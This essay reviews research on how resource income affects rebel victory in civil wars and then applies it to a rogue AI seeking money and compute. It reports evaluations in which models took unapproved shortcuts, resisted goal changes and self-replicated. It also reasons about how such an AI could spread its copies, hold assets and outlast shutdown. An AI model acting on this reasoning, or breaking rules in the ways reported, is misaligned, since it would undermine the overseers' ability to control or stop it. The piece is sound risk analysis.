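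Buying tanks may not make rich guerrillas more likely to win. Rebels in conventional wars often begin with heavy weapons because part of the army has joined them. Many of the conventional wars after the Cold War were fought between factions of a former national army, as in the former Yugoslavia. These factions had trained officers and working supply systems, which are harder to buy than tanks. The type of warfare changed during only 12 of the 147 wars in the main dataset, so there is little evidence on whether switching helps rebels win.

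In a third type of civil war, both sides are poorly armed. Balcells and Kalyvas classify Liberia's civil war this way. Half of the wars of this type ended in a draw, which in their data means that the government had to concede some of the rebels' demands.

### Drugs and decisive endings

Some resources may make a war more likely to end in outright victory by ruling out a compromise. Graham's (2011) master's thesis, *Decisive Victories or Negotiated Settlements*, applies this idea to drugs. Former rebels cannot openly keep selling drugs under a peace agreement, so the government has to compensate them for the lost income. If this costs more than the government is willing to pay, the war continues until one side wins.

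Two left-wing Colombian groups, the ELN and the lesser-known EPL, illustrate the argument. Both recruited among poor people in the north, and each had a few thousand fighters at its peak. The army nearly destroyed both in the 1970s. The ELN recovered by kidnapping people and extorting money from companies, and it is still fighting. The EPL continued to find the war hard to sustain and made peace in 1991. Comparing two groups cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences between their leaders, but both fought the same enemy in the same country.

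Graham then tested the argument on 81 wars. The estimated chance of a decisive ending was 1.2 per cent in countries that did not grow coca or opium and 11.3 per cent in those that did. The coefficient was 1.83 with a standard error of 1.56, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. None of the resource measures had a significant relationship with decisive endings. For alluvial diamonds, the 95 per cent range runs from almost eliminating the odds of a decisive ending to multiplying them by nearly 200, which is too wide to show whether diamonds make such an ending more or less likely.

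The thesis deserves less weight than the published studies. Its model has sixteen variables for only 81 wars, and it records whether drugs or diamonds existed in the country, not whether rebels sold them. A decisive ending could also be a victory for either the government or the rebels. The theory may help explain why drug wars are hard to settle, but the FARC's 2016 peace agreement does not fit it well.

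### Why a null result says little

There is no significant link between resource income and rebel victory in Conrad and colleagues' data. But rebel victories are so uncommon that this is only weak evidence that the money doesn't help rebels win.

Suppose researchers have data on 160 finished wars, half with resource-funded rebels and half without. If 15 per cent of the groups without resource money win, that is 12 victories. If resource money raises the chance of victory by half, 18 of the funded groups should win. The expected difference is only six victories, which random variation will often hide. A standard test would find a significant effect in fewer than one in four studies of this size. Even if the money doubled the chance of victory, the test would miss the effect more than a third of the time.

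Adding control variables usually makes the problem worse. So does combining outright government and rebel victories into one category, because resource money could make one more common and the other rarer. The statistics give no good evidence that resource income helps rebels win, but they are too weak to rule it out. Studying individual wars can at least show what rebels did with the money and what decided the fighting.

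### UNITA: a rich army against a richer one

Before UNITA depended on diamonds, South Africa and the United States spent years arming it against Angola's Marxist government. They stopped in the early 1990s. In September 1992 UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the first round of a presidential election and went back to war. UNITA seized diamond fields in the Cuango Valley and soon held more than half of the country. Graham cites an estimate that it controlled 60 to 70 per cent of Angola's diamonds in the 1990s. Global Witness estimated its diamond income at $3.7 billion between 1992 and 1998, or about $530 million a year.

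At first this strength brought concessions, as Cunningham and colleagues would expect. A 1994 peace agreement gave UNITA posts in a government of national unity. Savimbi could have become a vice-president, but he stayed away from the capital and used the pause in fighting to rearm. UN investigators later traced much of the weaponry to Bulgaria and found that UNITA had used false papers from Togo to buy it.

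By 1998 UNITA had tens of thousands of soldiers, tanks and long-range artillery. When the war resumed that December, UNITA beat back the army's first offensive and shelled the cities of Kuito and Malanje, but could not capture either. In the autumn of 1999 the army took UNITA's headquarters at Andulo and Bailundo in the central highlands, and UNITA lost much of its heavy equipment. By trying to fight a conventional war, UNITA had given the army fixed positions and large weapons to attack.

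The government could afford this offensive because it had oil. In 1999 foreign companies paid it close to $900 million for the right to explore new offshore blocks. The wells were at sea, where UNITA could not tax or sabotage them. UNITA may have been one of the richest rebel groups in history, but the government's income was several times larger.

UNITA had also lost its allies in neighboring countries. President Mobutu of Zaire had let it move diamonds and weapons through his country. Angola's government helped overthrow him in May 1997, and five months later it helped overthrow the president of Congo-Brazzaville, whose territory UNITA also used. International sanctions on UNITA's diamonds, which began in 1998, probably made them harder to sell. But the sanctions, the loss of these allies and the army's offensives came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

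UNITA returned to guerrilla warfare and survived for more than two years after losing its headquarters. The army emptied villages to cut off the rebels' food, and the villagers suffered terribly. Soldiers killed Savimbi on 22 February 2002, and UNITA's remaining commanders signed a ceasefire six weeks later. In *The Fates of African Rebels*, Day (2019) writes that UNITA "limped to defeat" after Savimbi's death before becoming Angola's second-largest political party.

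Diamond money helped UNITA survive by replacing the support it had received from South Africa and the United States, and it allowed UNITA to threaten major cities. But the government could outspend UNITA, which could not turn its money into enough military power to take and hold the capital.

### The RUF: close to power without being strong

Sierra Leone's government was much poorer than Angola's, and its army was in far worse condition. Some soldiers looted alongside the rebels, and civilians called them "sobels" (soldiers by day and rebels by night). The RUF could therefore come close to power with a force that would have stood little chance against a competent army.

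In early 1995 the RUF was approaching the capital, Freetown. The government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, which sent no more than a few hundred men. Within months they had driven the rebels away from Freetown and out of the Kono diamond fields. The government was short of cash, and a mining company with links to Executive Outcomes received a diamond concession in Kono. Both companies denied that the concession was payment for the fighting. If it was, the government financed the fighting much as a rebel leader does when he sells rights to a mine he hopes to capture.

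Two years later, in May 1997, junior army officers overthrew the elected government and invited the RUF to join them, so the rebels entered Freetown without fighting their way in. A Nigerian-led West African force drove this alliance from power in February 1998. Rebels and former soldiers fought their way back into the city in January 1999, killed thousands of people and lost it within weeks. The government then offered the RUF a share of power in the peace agreement of July 1999.

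The RUF wasted this opportunity. In May 2000 it took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage, and Britain sent troops to secure the capital. The authorities captured Foday Sankoh, the RUF's leader, later that month. RUF fighters also attacked Guinea, whose army retaliated heavily with artillery and helicopters. In May 2001 the UN banned Liberian diamond exports, the RUF's main route to the market. The UN peacekeeping force eventually grew to more than 17,000 troops, while the RUF disarmed.

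Day worked for an aid organisation in Makeni, the RUF's headquarters, and watched the movement collapse. The security chief began stopping him in the street to ask for rice. John "Bokello" Bangura, the main diamond commander, had been buying people rounds of Guinness but switched to cheaper local palm wine to make his remaining dollars last. Civilians with sticks chased another senior figure out of Kono. Most ordinary fighters handed in their weapons and left with an amnesty and the promise of vocational training. Day calls this a kind of "self-defeat", because the RUF had neither lost to Sierra Leone's army nor taken the power it was offered.

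This is one man's account of a few people, so it cannot prove why the movement failed. But it fits Humphreys's suggestion that diamond-funded groups break easily. Years of mining had made individual commanders rich for a while but had not given the RUF a civilian following or a functioning administration. When foreign pressure increased and the route through Liberia became harder to use, little else held the group together.

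### Taylor: victory after seven years

Charles Taylor crossed into Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire on Christmas Eve 1989 with fewer than 200 fighters. Libya had trained some of them, and Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire also supported him. By the following summer his National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL) had reached Monrovia, the capital.

Resource income cannot explain much of this advance, because Taylor had not yet built the timber business that later supported him. President Samuel Doe's army massacred civilians in Nimba County, where the invasion began, and the massacres made it easy for Taylor to recruit. The army also collapsed over much of the country. A breakaway rebel faction killed Doe in September 1990.

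Taylor still did not take the capital, Monrovia. A West African force led by Nigeria had landed in August and kept him out, and his major assault on the city in October 1992 failed. Timber, iron ore and other exports brought in enough money to maintain his army and his separate government in the interior, but not enough to build an army that could defeat the Nigerians.

Taylor finally came to power through an election. He improved his relations with Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, in 1995, and the factions signed peace agreements that led to a vote. He won the July 1997 election with about 75 per cent of the vote. Many voters expected him to restart the war if he lost. Resource income had helped him remain the most powerful faction leader long enough to benefit from that expectation, so his case is good evidence that survival can eventually lead to power.

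The case is also hard to classify, because a dataset might record a peace agreement even though the rebel leader got the office he had fought for. Some resource-funded groups listed under settlements may therefore have done nearly as well as those listed under victories.

### Kabila: other countries' armies

Laurent Kabila's alliance, the AFDL, began its rebellion in eastern Zaire in October 1996 and captured Kinshasa, about 1,500 kilometres away, in May 1997. The rebels did not pay for the campaign by mining, but a study that measures national resources might still count it as a quick resource war because Zaire had enormous deposits of copper, cobalt and diamonds.

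Rwanda wanted to destroy the Hutu forces that had carried out the 1994 genocide and were operating from refugee camps in eastern Zaire. Paul Kagame, then Rwanda's vice-president, said in July 1997 that his government had planned the rebellion and that Rwandan officers had led it. Uganda also helped, and Angola joined later because Mobutu was supporting UNITA. Mobutu's soldiers had gone without regular pay for years, and many looted the towns they were supposed to defend and ran away.

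Mining companies arrived when Kabila was already winning. His forces captured Lubumbashi, the centre of the copper region, on 9 April 1997. About a week later he signed contracts reportedly worth up to $1 billion with American Mineral Fields, a small company then based in Arkansas, which also let him use its jet. That sum covered investment over many years, so only a small part could have reached the rebels before they took Kinshasa a month later.

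As a rebel victory becomes more likely, buyers will pay more for booty futures, which are rights to resources that the rebels hope to capture. Rebels can therefore raise the most money when they are close to winning and have the least need for it. If rebels who sell these contracts tend to win, the reason may simply be that mining companies buy from rebels who were already likely to win.

Companies also have to worry that the victors will break the deal. Kabila's government cancelled a major American Mineral Fields contract within a year, and the company had to negotiate again. This risk should lower the price of booty futures further, especially those sold by a rebel leader whom nobody has reason to trust.

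### Sassou-Nguesso: oil money and Angolan troops

The four-month war in Congo-Brazzaville in 1997 is the most often cited evidence that booty futures can win a war. Denis Sassou-Nguesso had ruled the country from 1979 until he lost an election in 1992. In June 1997, shortly before another election, President Pascal Lissouba sent troops to surround his house and disarm his militia, the Cobras. Heavy fighting followed in Brazzaville, the capital.

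Lissouba later accused Elf, the French oil company that dominated production, of funding Sassou-Nguesso. Accounts of the war often give a figure of $150 million. If Elf did pay, it could expect a return from a former president it had done business with for years. But no public record settles how much Sassou-Nguesso received or what he promised for it, and Elf had also dealt extensively with Lissouba's government.

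Angola's intervention is much better documented. In October 1997 its troops and aircraft attacked on Sassou-Nguesso's side and helped capture the capital and Pointe-Noire, the oil port. Angola's leaders accused Lissouba of helping UNITA and separatists from Cabinda, Angola's oil-rich enclave to the north. The Cobras had fought for four months without taking the whole capital, and the war ended within days of the Angolan attack.

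Oil probably affected this outcome more by funding Angola's government than through any booty futures. That government used oil revenue to defeat UNITA at home and supported two successful rebellions in neighbouring countries. These victories fit Humphreys's suggestion that outsiders speed up the end of wars in resource-rich countries, except that Angola was mainly trying to remove UNITA's allies, not secure its neighbours' minerals.

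### Ten movements compared

The table lists ten movements with access to valuable resources. They are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the share that won is not an estimate of how often such groups win.

| Movement | Main resource | Foreign backing | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITA, Angola | Diamonds | South Africa and the United States until the early 1990s | Defeat, 2002 |
| RUF, Sierra Leone | Diamonds | Taylor's Liberia | Collapse and disarmament, 2002 |
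| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Timber, gems | China until 1991; Thai traders and officers | Defections and defeat, 1999 |
| NPFL, Liberia | Timber, iron ore | Libya, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire | Peace deal, then election victory, 1997 |
| AFDL, Zaire | Mining contracts, late in the war | Troops from Rwanda, Uganda and Angola | Took the capital, 1997 |
| Cobras, Congo-Brazzaville | Alleged oil money | Angolan troops | Took the capital, 1997 |
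| FARC, Colombia | Cocaine | Little; some refuge in Venezuela | Peace agreement, 2016 |
| Séléka, Central African Republic | Diamonds, gold | Fighters from Chad and Sudan | Took the capital, 2013 |
| KIA, Myanmar | Jade, rare earths | Little; trade with China | Unfinished |
| M23, Congo | Coltan, gold | Rwandan troops | Unfinished |

The three movements that took a capital by force all fought alongside foreign fighters against armies that were disintegrating or already badly divided. Their wars lasted less than a year, so none of them had spent years saving resource income for a final offensive or relied on the long survival that resource money is supposed to provide. The movements that lived off resources for a decade or more were defeated, reached an agreement, or are still fighting.

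Foreign backing was not enough on its own. UNITA and the Khmer Rouge both had powerful sponsors and failed to win. Balcells and Kalyvas found no clear link between outside support and rebel victory in their main models, but did find one in an alternative version of the analysis. Their measure combines military, financial and ideological help, so it may not distinguish a country that sends weapons from one that sends its army. This difference appears to matter in the table, but ten selected cases cannot establish how much.

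Day offers another explanation for why some African rebels succeed. He argues that a group led by former members of the political elite can use old contacts among officials and soldiers to win outright or negotiate its way back into power. Outsiders lack these contacts, so unless they win outright they tend to be defeated or fall apart. Sassou-Nguesso, a former president, and Taylor, a former senior official under Doe, were insiders, while Sankoh, a former army corporal, was an outsider. Kabila fits less well because he had spent decades on the margins of Zairean politics, but foreign armies made up for his lack of contacts.

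Day considers these political ties a better predictor of success than military capacity, while Aronson and colleagues emphasise the size of the rebel force. They may disagree less than they appear to, because a former president can bring trained soldiers and weapons with him. Resource income is not enough in either explanation, since a rebel leader still has to turn the money into an effective army or a political coalition, and outsiders may find both difficult to buy.

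Rebels have also won without much lootable wealth. Day names Uganda's National Resistance Army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front and the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Democratic Front as the clear victors in Africa. None of them relied mainly on diamonds, drugs or timber for funding. Comparing only resource-funded movements leaves out these successes and can make money look more necessary than it is.

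Two recent rebel victories offer a comparison with the African cases. The Taliban had earned money from opium for decades but retook Kabul only in August 2021, as American troops left and the Afghan army collapsed. Syria's rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 without holding the country's main oilfields, after wars elsewhere had weakened or distracted his foreign allies.

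## What the findings imply for a resource-seeking AI

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could gather money and computing power against the will of the people who are supposed to control it. Like a rebel group, such an AI would depend on assets that a state could try to seize. In civil wars, resource income seems to help rebels keep fighting more than it helps them win. If the same were true of AI, a system could become rich without coming close to taking power.

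### Why an AI might seek resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. One is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, defended the more general instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. For example, a system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes could both benefit from more computing power, even if neither values it for its own sake.

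*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple formal version. Let $\Pi_1$ be the plans open to an AI now, $\Pi_2$ a larger set that includes them all, and $V(\pi)$ how well a plan $\pi$ serves the AI's goal. Then:

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi)$$

Gaining resources gives an AI more plans to choose from, but its best plan is guaranteed to be at least as good as before only if the old plans remain available and work as well as they did. Acquiring resources can provoke a response that makes the old plans worse. An AI that steals computing power may lose the option of working undisturbed, much as rebels who seize a mine attract the army.

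Resources can be useful to an agent that is not willing to do whatever it takes to get them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which is much harder to establish than the first. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

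Thorstad accepts that training can give an AI goals that nobody intended. One simple agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he doubts that capable language models would go wrong badly enough to threaten humanity. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer in a conversation may not predict its behaviour when working alone on a long task.

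Two other philosophers see some truth in the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, but predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

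### How often current models take what they should not

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It could cut back services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

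The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. The instructions allowed the shortcut in two of the eight test conditions, so the overall rate does not measure only disobedience. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

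Azarm and Wei (*SysAdmin*, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated computer system and estimated that they sought power in 0 to about 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Other failures, including the models' resistance to having their goals changed, were more pronounced.

Serious incidents have happened despite these low rates. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Exceeding the limits of a test is different from building up wealth for later use, and most of the evidence so far concerns agents that break rules to finish a job. That evidence is a poor guide to whether an AI would try to live off stolen resources for years.

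### Income and survival in tests

To survive without its owners, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run copies on other machines, get money or computing power for them, and keep control of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, tests these abilities separately in a controlled environment. Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. Some models persuaded simulated people to give them money. All the models failed the identity check, which suggests they would have struggled to use ordinary banks without human help. The Institute expected better image generation to improve results on this check.

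The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes rapid progress on 11 of these tests. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 per cent. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. It added that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world.

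AI capabilities have grown since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the success rate on vulnerable test servers rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two models released within about a year of each other.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust, though it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without public notice, so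 the report may leave out relevant evidence.

Resource income seems to help rebels survive, but the models in these tests were better at getting money than at keeping control of the machines they would need to stay running. An AI with plenty of money could therefore still be easy to shut down, at least for now.

### The case for optimism

A brief search found no work that applies the research on lootable resources to AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* comes closest, but it starts from a general theory of why wars happen, not from evidence about rebel finance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that smaller wars could pressure governments into deploying AI systems with badly chosen goals. The comparison between rebels and AI below is therefore an inference, and nobody has data from a long conflict between an AI and a state that could test it.

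The optimistic argument combines two findings about rebels with three inferences about AI:

1. Finding: rebels with resource income fight longer, but the data do not show that they win more often.
2. Inference: an AI with an income would also gain mainly the ability to survive attempts to shut it down.
3. Finding: the resource-rich movements that took a capital by force had foreign fighters on their side and faced armies that were divided or falling apart.
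4. Inference: an AI would also need force, organisation and a weak opponent, and money alone would not provide them.
5. Inference: an AI could therefore stay rich for years without being able to take power.

The first finding is weaker than it appears because the data include few rebel victories. The inferences about AI also depend on an AI resembling a rebel group in relevant ways, and the resemblance is closer for some mechanisms than for others.

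### Which assets a state could seize

Rebels who smuggle can change routes when the army arrives, but rebels who rely on a mine have to defend it. An AI's assets would include some of each kind. The comparisons in the table are inferences:

| Asset | Closest rebel equivalent | How easily it moves | How a state could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Smuggled diamonds | Very easily | Stop exchanges from converting it |
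| Copies of the model's weights | None | Very easily, and copying leaves the original intact | Find and delete every copy |
| Bank accounts | Fees that traders pay through a bank | Fairly easily, but banks check identities | Freeze them |
| Rented computing power | Timber that needs a neighbour's port | Replaceable if another provider will sell | Have the provider close the account |
| A data centre of its own | An industrial mine | Hardly at all | Seize it or cut the power |

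Money and copies of an AI's weights would be even easier to move than diamonds. But weights do nothing until they run on a machine, which needs electricity and sits in some country's territory. An AI that rented a little computing power from each of many providers would be like a smuggler, and closing one account would do it little harm, while one that needed thousands of specialised chips working together would be more like the operator of a mine. An AI's income might therefore keep a small operation going for a long time, but a large one would be easier to find and stop.

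Spreading out helps an AI survive, as it does rebels. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, notes that when many copies exist, losing any one is less serious. If an AI runs at ten sites, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being shut down in a given month, the chance of losing all ten that month is about one in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$). But identical copies share weaknesses. If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a flaw that exposes every copy at once, the chance of losing everything is at least 10 per cent. Rebel bands led by different people are less likely to share such a flaw.

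### Whether an AI would settle for profit

Some rebels seem content to live off one valley's resources without taking the capital, partly because people can enjoy being rich. An AI that wanted money only as a means to something else would have no such reason to settle for a comfortable income. If its goal could absorb unlimited resources, more money would always be useful. An AI with a limited goal, such as finishing an assigned task, might have no use for more money once the task was done. The shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests look more like the behavior of an AI with a limited goal, although the tests were too short to reveal a plan for accumulating wealth.

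Even an AI with unlimited ambitions might prefer a peaceful income to a fight it would probably lose. Tarsney's conclusion suggests that such an AI would find power a more attractive goal as its chance of gaining near-absolute power rose. A peace that depended on the AI's poor chances of winning would therefore end if those chances improved enough.

Each side's fear of the other could also end a profitable peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the human authorities choose between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down, while the AI chooses between staying peaceful and trying to seize control. When peace suits both sides, it can last as long as each expects the other to keep it, but if each expects an attack, both will attack. If the AI gains from confrontation whatever the authorities do, only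 the violent outcome is stable. Even an AI that was satisfied with its income would therefore have to convince the authorities that it was.

Collusion might be possible without formal trust, as it was between enemies in Angola's diamond fields. By inference, a company or government that profited from a rogue AI's work might prefer to leave it running. That would help the AI survive, as Thai buyers helped the Khmer Rouge survive, but it would not show that the AI could win.

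### Copies in place of commanders

Resource wealth can weaken a rebel movement when commanders have their own income and no longer need the leader. An AI made up of identical copies might avoid this problem. In the earlier example, requiring five commanders to agree cut the chance of a peace deal from 80 to 33 per cent. Five copies that reasoned identically from the same information would all make the same choice, so the chance would stay at 80 per cent. Identical reasoning could also lead all five to agree to attack.

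Copies might still come into conflict, because they could receive different instructions or learn different things after they separated. *Rational agents have universal drives* also argues that each copy will usually want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies' commitment. But a copy has no family to enrich and no obvious reason to hide diamonds from its leader. Copies therefore seem less likely to splinter than rebel commanders, which counts against the optimistic argument.

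AI could also reduce the number of people needed to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The paper focuses on human leaders who use loyal AI systems, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI acting for itself. Such an AI might need to recruit far fewer people than UNITA did, though it would still need some way to use physical force.

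### Deals with a state

In Fearon's model of civil war, the government will grow stronger and break the deal. The main danger with AI may be that the AI does this instead. Goldstein argues that humans cannot trust a bargain with an AI whose capabilities are growing, because it will be able to demand better terms later.

An example with invented numbers shows how his model works. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 100 in each of two periods. War destroys a fifth of them, and the winner of a war in the first period takes what is left in both. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning in the first period and a 90 per cent chance in the second.

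- If humans fight now, they can expect $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 200 = 144$.
- If they wait, the AI can expect $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 72$ from fighting in the second period. It will not accept less than that, so humans can keep at most 28 in that period.
- Even if humans keep everything in the first period, peace is worth at most 128 to them, so they do better to attack now.

If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 30 per cent, humans could keep up to 76 in the second period. Peace could then be worth up to 176 to them, and they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein therefore proposes capping improvements in AI capability, and also measuring capability better so that the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win.

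*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar commitment problem. If humans and the AI cannot bind themselves in advance, they have to renegotiate when the AI is more capable and less dependent on humans. An AI that does not care about humans and has strong bargaining power can leave them with less than the model's baseline payoff, even while it depends on them completely.

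The AI would also have reason to distrust the state. If it accepted an off-switch, it would be like a rebel army that disarms. Goldstein describes the off-switch as a bargain that itself shifts power, and such bargains are unusually hard to reach.

An AI might, however, make promises that a rebel leader cannot. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that criminal systems might agree to add respect for the law to their goals to avoid being locked up. If outsiders could verify such a change, the commitment problem would be much smaller than in a civil war, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it, such as when several parties bind themselves to incompatible demands.

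### When time favours the AI

Rebels rarely become much more capable just by surviving. Some do grow stronger, and *The Challenges of Next Gen Insurgency* notes that insurgencies that accumulate enough power may move from symbolic attacks to greater use of force. But Aronson and colleagues found that longer insurgencies did not end more favourably for the rebels. An AI might turn income into capability much more directly than rebels can, in which case a long stalemate would favour it.

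An AI could already become more effective by renting more machines, even without any improvement in its underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents could solve different and harder tasks when it let them use more computing power. An AI might also pay for research into better models, which could earn more money to pay for further research.

A small extension of the earlier model of civil war shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking power in its first year, while governments have a 10 per cent chance of eliminating it. The conflict continues until one of these happens. The table gives the AI's chance of eventual victory under different assumptions, all of them invented:

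| What changes over time | AI's yearly chance of winning | Governments' yearly chance of winning | AI wins eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| The AI improves | 1%, doubling each year | 10% | 54% |
| Both improve | 1%, doubling each year | 10%, doubling each year | 9% |
| The AI improves, but governments act forcefully from the start | 1%, doubling each year | 40% | 9% |

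In the first row, income that only prolonged the conflict would not be especially dangerous. In the second, the AI becomes more dangerous every year it survives, and the comparison with rebels becomes misleading. If income pays for both survival and growing capability, the finding that rich rebels do not clearly win more often gives little reassurance.

AI capabilities are improving fast enough to take this possibility seriously. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and two newer models had already exceeded that trend. But AI companies achieved this progress by investing heavily in chips and staff, so an AI running on rented machines might not improve at the same rate.

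A rogue AI could get a more capable model for free by downloading one whose weights are public. But the new model might not share the old one's goals, so replacing itself could fail to advance them. The AI would also probably still be less capable than its opponents' models. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments and companies could use the newer closed models to search for the rogue AI, which would make the third row of the table more realistic than the second.

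States can also cut an AI off from things it cannot easily replace, by ordering data centres to disconnect it, freezing bank accounts and restricting the sale of advanced chips. A government fighting guerrillas in a forest has no equally direct way to disable them. The state's powers over an AI matter most while the AI still depends on human infrastructure, and the last row of the table shows the value of using them early.

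Using those powers effectively would require governments to find the AI and act together. One country that left its data centres open could sustain a rogue AI, as Rwanda has sustained M23's mineral trade. Its government might refuse to close them, or might be too weak to enforce the order. Goldstein considers weak states especially vulnerable to an AI rebellion, citing Fearon and Laitin's work on where civil wars start.

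Cutting off an AI's income could also make it behave worse. Some Congolese militias turned to looting after they lost mineral buyers, and AI models tested by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues took more shortcuts when the approved method stopped working. The comparison is loose because those models were trying to finish a task and had no income to protect. But it suggests that freezing an AI's accounts while leaving its machines running could be riskier than shutting down both at once.
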